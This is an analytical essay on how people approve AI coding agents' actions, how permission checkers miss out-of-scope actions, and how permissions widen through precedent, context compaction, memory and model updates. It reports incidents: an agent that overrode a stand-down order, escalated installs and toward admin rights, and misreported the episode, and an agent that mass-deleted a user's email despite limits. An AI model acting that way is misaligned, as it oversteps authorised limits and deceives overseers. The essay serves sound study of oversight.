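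Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may be partly right, but people can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to permission, such as preferring a different design, and they have much less to object to in a request to run the tests.

Many users also arrange not to be asked. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point used the mode that bypasses permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users grant more autonomy as they gain experience. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and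 colleagues, 2026) cites usage records showing that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they have not necessarily stopped supervising it.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Measuring attention requires a request that people ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

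The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Claude Code's checker, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers refused six that it had allowed. Blocking every command that either a tester refused or the checker blocked would therefore have stopped 943, less than one percentage point more than the checker alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a plausible reason, but Anthropic's post doesn't specify whether the timing of the commands was random. If people who clicked quickly saw more prompts, they would make up more of the later results, and the refusal rate could fall even without fatigue. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session.

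The study probably understates how well people catch bad commands in ordinary work. Anthropic makes the checker and published the result to explain why it was turning the checker on by default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, on code that wasn't theirs, so a bad command couldn't damage anything they cared about. Some may have assumed, correctly, that approving it would do no harm. A developer whose own database was at risk might look more carefully.

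Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 in which people were doing their own work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have had riskier tasks. A model graded the harm, and the figures don't cover sessions that weren't flagged.

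The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that automatic review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that the checker still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He wants more independent confirmation, particularly of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

### Dangerous and unauthorised are different questions

Independent researchers found that the same product's checker missed 54% of out-of-scope actions in one test and 70% in another. These results are compatible with the 89% figure, because Anthropic's testers and checker had to recognise that a command was dangerous, while the independent tests concerned whether the user had authorised an action.

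A checker could be good at catching commands that look dangerous whoever requested them, such as wiping a disk, but poor at catching actions that look routine and are out of scope, such as deleting a stale branch that belongs to a colleague. Anthropic says it aims the classifier at actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment, whereas most of the out-of-scope actions in the test with the 54% miss rate broke a rule that nobody had written down.

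Users may be better than a model at catching harmless-looking actions that they didn't want. A user who wants only six branches deleted knows that limit even if they never typed it, but a checker has no way to read it. Anthropic's testers didn't have this kind of knowledge because they had no wishes of their own about the project. The study therefore compared people with a model on a task that favours the model, and it can't show how often users would stop such actions.

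### What developers say they do

Surveys suggest that working developers give many requests little attention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues questioned 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

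Developers who reviewed agents' code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Code review can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. People who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, against 43% of those who knew of none). This difference remained after adjusting for how long and how often people had used agents, but it doesn't show that awareness makes people less careful.

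Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges, so people with a high overall approval rate may still take more care with riskier requests. These answers are self-reported, and the researchers suspect that more people have become careless than admit it.

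Reading a request closely doesn't help much if it leaves out the action's effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 31 of those, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but its effect depends on a script that the prompt doesn't show.

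A refusal can be unclear too. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests while debugging with Codex. After a while the agent stopped asking and tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it respected the refusals. Someone who refuses to let an agent read a password file may object to the agent reading that file, or to any solution that needs the password. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say which they mean.

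### Yan's simulated day

Most of this evidence comes from people who work with software. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 Americans who don't, and gave them requests in plain language. Each person supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and travel plans. Eleven actions, such as booking a $35 ride, were required by the day's stated goals. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those goals and included buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

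The experiment compared three ways of giving permission:

- **Approval of every action.** The participant allowed or denied all 18.
- **Automatic review.** A model had sorted the actions before the study. Eight ran without a prompt, and the participant decided on the other ten, which included all seven overreach actions.
- **Standing rules.** Before the day began, the participant chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

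Standing rules blocked the least overreach, even though people make them calmly and in advance, in terms of consequences they understand.

| | Approval of every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

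After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants completed most of the required actions under every design.

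The rules were weak mainly because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "Ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "Never" for 16 and "Do it automatically" for 10. The overreach actions came up 245 times in this group. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "Do it automatically" rules allowed 15. Participants had to decide on the other 199 as they arose, and they approved 133. They had therefore explicitly approved 90% of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

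People in this group were also more likely to approve each of the seven actions when asked.

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
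| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of this pattern may come from who saw the prompts. People who had chosen "Never" for private information didn't get a request to read their messages, so the final column leaves out those most likely to refuse. That can't explain the overall result, which counts the actions blocked by "Never" rules and still favours the other two designs. People with rules may have approved more because they felt the rules already protected them, but Yan's study can't show this because the designs differed in several ways at once.

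"Ask me first" was a sensible choice for three of the four categories. Each contained both wanted and unwanted actions, so a firm rule would have either blocked some wanted actions or allowed some unwanted ones. But every private-information action in the script was overreach, so "Never" would have blocked only unwanted actions. Participants couldn't know this when they set their rules, and 23 of the 35 chose "Ask me first" for this category.

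### Does approving an extra action authorise it?

One could object that Yan's measure counts consent as failure, since the participants read a plain description of each action and said yes. If somebody is happy for the assistant to ring the airport, the call is authorised, even if the original task didn't cover it. Agency law also lets a principal extend an agent's authority by agreeing to something new.

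The objection is convincing for the phone call, which nearly everyone approved under all three designs, but weaker for some of the other actions. Before the simulated day, participants had said how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions. In the standing-rules group, 56 of the prompts for overreach actions matched an earlier answer of "Never", and people approved 24 of them. About half the group did this at least once. Their approval doesn't show whether they reconsidered when they saw the particular case or went along with an assistant that was already under way.

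Participants reported feeling highly in control under all three designs, so that feeling wasn't a useful guide either. The study covered one short scripted day and involved no real money or messages. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment had ended, but the result was similar among the 94 participants recruited before then.

### Predicting the answer from earlier answers

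If people tire of answering, software could learn how they usually answer and decide for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built such a system for permission to share personal data with an agent's tools. They asked 205 Americans to imagine training a personal assistant and to say, for each piece of data, whether the assistant should always share it, share it this once, withhold it this once or never share it. The system predicts a user's choices by combining a language model, which reads the user's earlier decisions as examples, with a second component that uses the choices of people who have answered similarly.

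Its predictions matched people's answers 85.1% of the time, and its confident predictions matched 94.4% of the time. With no history for a user, it was right 66.9% of the time, and using decisions from one to four earlier queries raised that by 10.8 percentage points. People's choices tended to be consistent within a subject such as entertainment, but less so within finance and travel.

A predictor can match people's answers without serving their interests. Participants shared data that a tool didn't need about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the tool needed it, and about 38% of the time when they recognised that it didn't, even though every question carried a warning that the agent might collect too much. A predictor that learns from these answers will also learn to overshare, and its oversharing will be scored as accurate.

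Salerno and colleagues raise a related objection, that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a stable preference. A system trained on the 1,053 testers' clicks, for example, would infer that they didn't mind dangerous commands, and its confidence would increase as they tired. Yan suggests a safer use of the same records, where the system proposes a narrow rule for the user to confirm. After the user approves several messages to one person, for instance, the system could offer to allow messages to that person while still asking about anyone new.

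*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for comparing such designs and tests six permission assistants in three scenarios. It found that user input can greatly strengthen privacy and security, and that AI help can reduce the effort, but no design was best everywhere. Three kinds of simulated user supplied the answers, so the comparison shows how each assistant handles a given pattern of behaviour, including fatigue, but not how often real people behave that way. According to Yan, the evaluation also showed that a broader rule an assistant derives from one decision may not suit the next case.

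### Fewer decisions about larger things

Given the difference between 97% and 39%, another possible remedy is to ask people less often and about larger units, such as a whole plan. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. In its simulation, sending more actions to a person improves oversight up to a point and then makes it worse. This pattern still needs testing on real reviewers, but the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it.

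Plans also make it easier to spot the kinds of problems people look for. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, the most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason. A misunderstanding is often visible in a plan, even when each command looks correct on its own.

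The argument against approving plans is that people give up control over whatever the plan doesn't mention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. An agent can depart from its plan when something fails, and the person may not be watching by then. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people who rarely intervene lose the knowledge and skill to do it well. Salerno and colleagues cite a 48-participant experiment by Zhou and others in which people preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, when an early mistake may already have spoiled the later steps.

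Existing products offer few options between these positions. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tend either to interrupt the user constantly or to review actions automatically with little transparency or control. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) say in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that every current commercial method for reducing prompts either trusts the agent with more, as "always allow" does, or depends on a correctly configured sandbox. They cite Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%.

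Current evidence suggests that removing most prompts for routine commands would give up little real control, because people exercise little control when they answer them. Removing prompts for deletions, payments and messages to other people could give up more, because users say they examine those requests more closely and may know about limits that no checker can see. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. Either kind of check-in could be combined with approving a plan first.

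Approving a plan shows more about what a user permits when the plan is specific. "Remove the stale branches" is just as vague as "clean up my old branches", so a user who typed the second and approves the first still hasn't said which branches can go. If the plan lists each branch, they can at least object to a particular one. Whether people would spot an unwanted branch is still unknown, because a 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch. Researchers could find out by repeating the experiment with the 1,053 testers, with one unwanted deletion added to a plan for the participants' own projects.

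## Scope creep when the words stay the same

An agent can keep acting on an approval long after the user gave it. Suppose the user with 20 branches adds "clean up my old branches every Friday" to the project's instruction file. For the first month, the agent deletes only merged branches on the user's computer. In the second month, it also deletes the user's stale branches from the team's server. Nobody has edited the file or approved anything new, but the agent now treats the same sentence as permission to do more.

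Scope creep by reinterpretation happens when a reader starts to interpret a grant as permitting something new, although the user hasn't changed the words or given new consent. The reader can be the agent, a permission checker or another person. If S₁ and S₂ are the sets of (action, object, environment) triples that the reader considers permitted at the earlier and later times, there is creep whenever S₂ contains a triple that S₁ doesn't. This is true even if S₂ has lost other triples, because the user never agreed to the new ones.

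### What counts as creep

Several other problems look similar. The table applies the definition to the Friday instruction.

| What happens | Creep by reinterpretation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves another kind of deletion each week | No | Each addition has its own consent |
| A colleague adds "including the ones on the server" to the file | No | The words have changed |
| The file says "never touch the server", and the agent deletes a branch there | No | The agent breaks a clear limit, which still means what it meant |
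| The agent deletes all 13 old branches on the first Friday | No | The reading is generous from the start and doesn't grow |
| The agent deletes local branches in May and remote ones too in June | Yes | The same words now cover more |

The distinction matters because trying out an instruction first guards against the other problems but not against creep. A user who sees the agent interpret the instruction correctly may reasonably stop watching, but the agent's interpretation can still broaden later.

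Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, study a related problem, in which an agent exceeds its authority during a single task. In their example, an agent meant to draft a follow-up email from a contact record also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox. They compare each action with a boundary they fixed in advance, so they measure overreach rather than changes in how anyone interprets a permission.

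Scope creep can be hard to distinguish from a change in the facts. If three active branches fall out of use over the summer, the agent may delete more branches in September than in June. That isn't creep, because the agent is still interpreting the permission the same way.

Silence is less clear. Suppose the agent reports its deletions every Friday and the user never objects. The user has arguably consented to the wider practice if they read the reports, but if they don't, they haven't consented to it and the change is scope creep.

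Software can also change the agent's copy of an instruction, for instance by summarising a long conversation. The definition is based on what the user wrote, because a user who has changed nothing has no reason to expect a different result.

Changing what checks an agent's actions can also be a borderline case of scope creep. When Anthropic made its classifier the default in Claude Code, the agent could take some actions without the prompt they used to trigger, though users' instructions stayed the same. Whether users had also given it more permission depends on whether being asked was part of what they had agreed to and whether they knew about the change.

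Random variation can also look like scope creep. Claude Code's checker has given different verdicts on the same actions in repeated runs, so a changed verdict is evidence of creep only if the change persists across repeated tests.

### An old approval becomes a precedent

Suppose a user approves a force-push on Monday. On Tuesday, the agent proposes a force-push to another branch, and the checker allows it because of Monday's approval. Anthropic writes that "one approval isn't a pattern". In most of the classifier misses that the company examined, the classifier had mistaken a nearby remark by the user for consent. Anthropic calls such remarks "approval-shaped evidence".

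The finding rests on at most about nine misses, so "most" could mean five or fewer. It also combines generous readings of vague requests, such as treating "Clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, with scope creep, such as treating Monday's approval as covering Tuesday's action. Anthropic doesn't say how many misses were of each kind.

An assistant can reasonably rely on precedent where the new action resembles the old one in whatever made the old one need approval. People want this, since it would be tiresome if a human assistant had to ask again about every routine errand, and under agency law, past dealings help determine what a principal's words mean. But Monday's user may have known that nobody else was working on that branch. If a colleague has unpublished changes based on the second branch, the earlier approval doesn't show that the user accepts the risk to those changes.

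### A refusal that lasted six hours

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a case at a University of Cincinnati research lab in which a general goal outweighed a specific refusal. The lab used six AI agents. The main one, running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily operations and had unrestricted shell access. Another, running Claude Opus 4.6, provided independent oversight.

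The lab's principal investigator asked both agents about a developer tool. The main agent recommended "immediate installation". The oversight agent objected that nobody had examined the security implications or shown a need for the tool, and the investigator agreed to wait. The oversight agent then told the main agent to "stand down" on the installation, and the main agent acknowledged the message.

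Six hours later, the investigator forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion, and asked whether the agent had any insights from the day. The agent replied that the lab's systems were brittle, which was partly true, and that the tool was the solution. The investigator answered "continué", a Spanish cue that he habitually used to mean "keep talking". The agent wrote that it would install the tool "with your approval" and ran the first command in the same turn, without waiting for a reply. It then went further each time something failed:

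1. The installer stopped to ask for confirmation, which the agent couldn't give.
2. The agent ran the command again with an option that skips the question. This installed 107 components and overwrote the registry that listed the lab's own 17.
3. It tried to set up the tool's login, which failed because a program was missing, so it installed that program for the whole computer.
4. The login failed again for lack of another package. The agent tried to install that one with administrator rights, and the system refused.

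The investigator noticed, asked the agent what it was installing, and wrote "Stop". The agent stopped, about twelve minutes after the thread had arrived. The next day, the oversight agent found and removed the step 3 program, but nobody discovered the 107 components or the damaged registry until a fuller review three days after the incident.

The main agent had conflicting standing instructions to ask first about anything uncertain and to "be resourceful before asking". Neither mentioned installing software, and nothing established which took priority. Cuadros and Maiga conclude that the general instruction to be proactive prevailed over the specific refusal once the thread made the tool seem more attractive. When the investigator questioned the agent afterwards, it said the benefits were so high that they surely invalidated the order to stand down. Cuadros and Maiga treat this explanation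 as a story produced after the event, not as evidence of what happened inside the model. The main agent had earlier reported the episode to the oversight agent as an installation that failed for technical reasons.

The case only partly fits the definition of creep. The order to stand down was clear, so installing the tool broke a rule. But the agent's announcement suggests that it took "continué" as new consent. Its standing instructions, which hadn't led to any comparable installation in about two weeks of operation, now seemed to cover one. A person might also have misread "continué", since "go on" is ambiguous just after somebody has proposed a solution, but a person who remembered the refusal would probably have checked. The word can't explain the agent's attempt to gain administrator rights.

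A single case can't show what caused the behaviour. Installing the tool was already the agent's goal before the thread arrived, and almost nothing in the system could have stopped it. Cuadros built and operated the system and also investigated the case, though the timeline comes from logs. The paper recommends storing a refusal as a rule that software enforces, because a message is only one more piece of text that influences the model's output.

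### A limit lost from a long conversation

In the Cincinnati case, the agent had received the refusal and acted against it. An agent can also lose a limit through compaction. A model can process only so much text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary. If the summary leaves out a limit, the model continues without it.

Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, described this happening to her in a February 2026 account reproduced by Willison (2026). Yue had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and according to Yue, the agent lost the instruction. It began deleting emails in bulk, and one of its commands carried the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING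 in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for a list of emails to keep. Over about two minutes, Yue told it three times from her phone to stop, without success, and then ran to the computer to stop it there.

Only the first part of the incident is scope creep, when the agent went from suggesting deletions to making them while Yue's words stayed the same. Carrying on after "Stop don't do anything" is a different failure, because that message was new and had only one meaning. Yue's explanation of the cause is plausible, but it is her own diagnosis. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, the agent later edited a memory file whose contents survive compaction.

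Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned the incident into an experiment. They asked an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest deletions from an inbox, and told it not to act until the user said so. After compaction, they sent a scripted message telling it to continue, without authorising any deletion. The agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30 of the 100 sessions.

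The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the limit (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). When the researchers repeated the limit in the user's next message, deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13. Losing the words therefore explains much of the problem but not all of it, since an agent can still delete emails when the limit is in its context. The summary may also have changed the task to deleting emails, as it did in one session the researchers describe.

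Summaries seem to lose limits more readily than goals. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. An AI judge found that the next summary dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch. This is probably because the agent can rediscover the goal from its own files, while a limit may exist only in the conversation.

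The losses also accumulate with repeated summaries. In a separate test, the task came with three rules against cheating, and the summariser had explicit instructions to preserve constraints. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two, because each summary builds on the last and nothing restores a missing rule. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex dropping an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.51. Salle and colleagues didn't find that this caused cheating, since the cheating in their runs began before the first summary.

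*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes limits that compaction deletes from limits that remain in a long conversation but lose their influence. Saving a limit elsewhere helps with deletion but may not help with loss of influence. The paper also describes an attack in which someone plants material that biases the summary against keeping a legitimate limit, so an outsider could widen a permission without asking the agent to do anything.

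### Instructions that change hands

A permission can widen when one agent passes work to another. A main agent told to "clean up my old branches" might tell a second agent to delete 13 branches, listing each by name. The second agent receives this where the user's request would normally be, so, as Anthropic points out, the task looks fully authorised. Claude Code's test for explicit intent makes this worse, because the main agent's list names the exact action and every branch. The user didn't specify these details, and precise wording is good evidence of consent only if the user wrote it.

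Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when the main agent hands over the task, while the original request is still available for comparison. It checks again when the results come back, in case the second agent was misled by something it read. Anthropic hasn't published how often either check catches a widened instruction.

An agent's long-term memory can make it unclear who said something. Suppose a user has told a travel assistant to "book my usual seat". On one trip, the assistant suggests business class and the user ignores the suggestion. If the assistant's memory later records business class as the user's preference, the old instruction now covers a more expensive ticket.

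Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested how often this happens. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user stated something directly. In the other, the same statement came from a source that couldn't authorise its later use, such as a tool's report or the assistant's own suggestion. They then condensed the conversations into notes using seven memory-writing methods, each run with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some notes gave an unauthorised statement more authority than its source had. The remaining combination avoided the error only because it recorded none of those statements.

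On average, the notes included 26.0% of the unauthorised statements. They gave too much authority to about two-thirds of these, or 17.8% of all the unauthorised statements. When the researchers gave agents notes that omitted the source, the agents took the prohibited action 50.3% of the time. In a test of the whole process, from conversation to action, the rate was 16.9%. Labelling each note with its source's authority cut that rate to zero, while the share of legitimate tasks completed stayed at about 40%. The researchers designed the conversations to expose the problem, so these aren't rates for ordinary use, but they show that keeping a statement's words without its source can be enough to turn it into a permission.

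### A new reader for old words

A standing instruction may stay in force after the AI service that interprets it has changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which concerns fairness audits of AI services, distinguishes two such changes. In "version drift", the provider keeps the same model but changes how it is delivered. In "product drift", the provider replaces the model or redirects requests to another one. Users may see the same name in either case, and nothing in an answer reveals the change.

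A model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a Claude model whose provider promises not to alter its weights reasoned before answering in 59% of trials in June. When the researchers later tried to recover the June set-up, the model reasoned first in every trial. A model that checks requests against a permission could decide differently about the same request if it reasons more.

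Providers can also change the rules that accompany the user's words. Anthropic explains that Claude Code users who keep its built-in rules inherit updates to them. Those rules once blocked pushes to a repository's main branch but now allow them. If a user's instruction file said "push your work when the tests pass" both before and after that change, the agent could now push to main even though nobody edited the file.

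Anthropic changed a rule here, but the user's wording stayed the same. Many users probably welcomed the change because the old rule blocked routine work. Whether they consented depends on what they knew, and people who install a software update rarely check how it affects a sentence they wrote months earlier.

### How the law handles old permissions and new uses

Lawmakers and courts have dealt with similar problems for longer. Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later process it in a way that is incompatible with them. Article 6(4) lists what a company must consider when it wants to use data for another purpose without asking for consent:

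- any link between the old and new purposes
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, particularly whether it is sensitive
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption

Suppose an agent has access to a user's email to find a flight confirmation. Using the same email to add the flight to the user's calendar is closely linked to the original purpose and has little effect on anyone. Reading messages from the user's doctor to recommend travel insurance does worse on nearly every factor. The test is useful for agents because it gives a reader something to compare besides the words. Applying it still takes judgement, and two models could weigh the factors differently.

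The test also gives less latitude than it may seem to when the original permission was consent. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, a company relying on consent must normally seek new consent for a new purpose, unless another legal basis fits better. An agent could likewise use the factors to decide when it must ask, rather than to justify not asking.

US surveillance law shows how much can depend on one word. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act allowed the FBI to obtain business records "relevant" to an authorised investigation. From May 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, accepted that this covered the bulk collection of phone companies' call records. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what people said. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant because investigators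 needed it to find the few records that mattered. The public learned of the programme in 2013.

In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a federal appeals court in New York rejected this interpretation. It held that records had to be relevant to a particular investigation, not just potentially useful in a future one. The government also argued that Congress had endorsed its interpretation by renewing the law in 2010 and 2011. The court disagreed because the public and many members of Congress hadn't known about the programme.

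Section 215 is an imperfect example of creep because the government read "relevant" broadly almost from the start. Congress added the word in March 2006, only two months before the first bulk order. That reading counts as growth mainly in comparison with what "relevant" had meant in older legal demands for documents, which was the comparison the court made. The court's answer on renewal applies more directly to agents. A user who leaves an instruction in place for a year hasn't approved the agent's current reading of it unless they know what that reading is.

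*AI (and other) Companies*, a February 2024 post by US Federal Trade Commission staff, warns that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it adopts looser data practices, such as using customers' data to train AI, and tells people only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. The definition of creep excludes such cases because the text is amended. Customers who suspect an amendment can at least compare the old terms with the new ones, but they have no second text to compare when a new model reads an old instruction more broadly.

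### Replaying one grant

The missing comparison is possible in another way. Researchers could keep one grant and one set of proposed actions, and have successive models and checkers judge them. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, offers a simple measure for such a test: the share of fixed requests whose outcome changes between two versions of a system. If g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the outcomes for request x,

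D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

For creep, the direction of the change matters. When the only outcomes are allowed and blocked, D = W + N, where W is widening (blocked before, allowed now) and N is narrowing (allowed before, blocked now). The table shows an invented test in which an earlier model and two possible successors judge whether each of the 20 branches may be deleted.

| | Earlier model | Successor A | Successor B |
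|---|---|---|---|
| Allows deleting merged local branches | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Allows deleting the user's stale remote branches | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Allows deleting any of the other ten | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total allowed | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Widening W | | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Narrowing N | | 0 | 0.20 |
| D | | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Successor B permits as many deletions as the earlier model, but the earlier model did not permit four of them, so counting approvals would not reveal the creep. Researchers would also need to run each version several times to learn how much it varies by chance, and to record the date, settings and default rules as well as the model's name.

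A provider could use the same material before releasing an update. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) recommends that a guardrail, after any change, should still block a predetermined set of forbidden effects and honour a predetermined set of lawful requests. The first set would reveal whether the permission had widened, and the second whether it had narrowed. The forbidden set would have to include borderline cases such as the stale remote branches, because creep is unlikely to begin with obviously dangerous actions.

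No published study appears to have tracked one permission over time and across successive model versions. Yang and colleagues came close when they sent the same recorded actions to different models, but they did so to compare the models' accuracy.

The closest complete experiment concerns peer review. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave 20 models the same scientific papers and the same instructions. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, accepted 82% of the papers in the main sample, while Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, accepted 12%. Of the 22 papers that both reviewed, 15 moved from accept to reject and none moved the other way. When Guo ran each version again, only one paper's verdict changed, so chance can't explain the shift. A more exact instruction didn't remove the gap, which was 79 percentage points when the prompt said that about 30% of submissions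 are accepted.

The two versions largely agreed about which papers were better. On another 57 papers, their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, although the shares they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. Two checkers applying a permission could likewise agree on which deletions are riskiest but disagree on which to allow. In Guo's test, the newer model was stricter, so a new reader may well narrow a permission. If an agent starts refusing work it used to do, the user will be inconvenienced but will notice. The user may not notice that a permission has widened until something is missing.

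Replaying a single sentence would test only the effects of a new model or new rules. To study precedents and lost limits, researchers would have to replay whole conversations with and without the earlier approval or the compaction, as Wang and colleagues did for the inbox. So far, experiments support the claim that limits are lost in summaries and sources in memory. The evidence on precedents and on refusals that give way to general goals consists of only a few cases, and the evidence on new models is an analogy from another task. None of this shows how often permissions widen in ordinary use.

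Claude Code has a command that prints its built-in rules, so users can already save the output after each update and compare it with the last. That would show a change to the rules, like the one about pushing to the main branch, but not a change in how the model interprets rules that have stayed the same.

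## Translating prose into scopes a machine can enforce

A system can have a model interpret a written permission once and save the result as a scope that a program enforces, rather than have a model interpret the same sentence before every action. A later change of model then can't alter what the sentence permits. Translation takes effort and can introduce mistakes, though, and it may seem unnecessary now that software can read ordinary language. German courts have been considering a version of this issue in a copyright case.

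### Is a plain sentence machine-readable?

The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit association that published a dataset of 5.85 billion image links and descriptions for training AI. To build it, LAION downloaded images in the second half of 2021 and used software to check whether each matched its description. One of the images was a preview of a Kneschke photograph on a stock agency's website. The agency prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like", according to a court press release reproduced in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026).

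Section 44b of the German Copyright Act, which implements an EU directive, lets people copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the copyright holder has reserved that use. For works available online, a reservation is effective only in "machine-readable form". Whether the agency's sentence met this condition has divided the courts:

- **September 2024.** The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim under a separate exception for scientific research. It also suggested that a plain sentence may be machine-readable, because modern AI can work out what it means, but *Landmark Court Decision in the EU* notes that the court took no final position. IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) points out that the court didn't address what language models could do in 2021, when LAION downloaded the image.
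- **December 2025.** The Hamburg Higher Regional Court ruled for LAION under both exceptions. It held that Kneschke hadn't shown that the sentence was machine-readable in the second half of 2021. The sentence didn't mention data mining, so a machine would have had to interpret it to find out whether it covered LAION's use.
- **2026.** The Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's appeal on 3 September. It is due to rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

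The appeal ruling concerns the technology of 2021. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* doubts that a court would rule the same way on identical events in 2025. If that is right, an unedited sentence can become machine-readable as machines improve.

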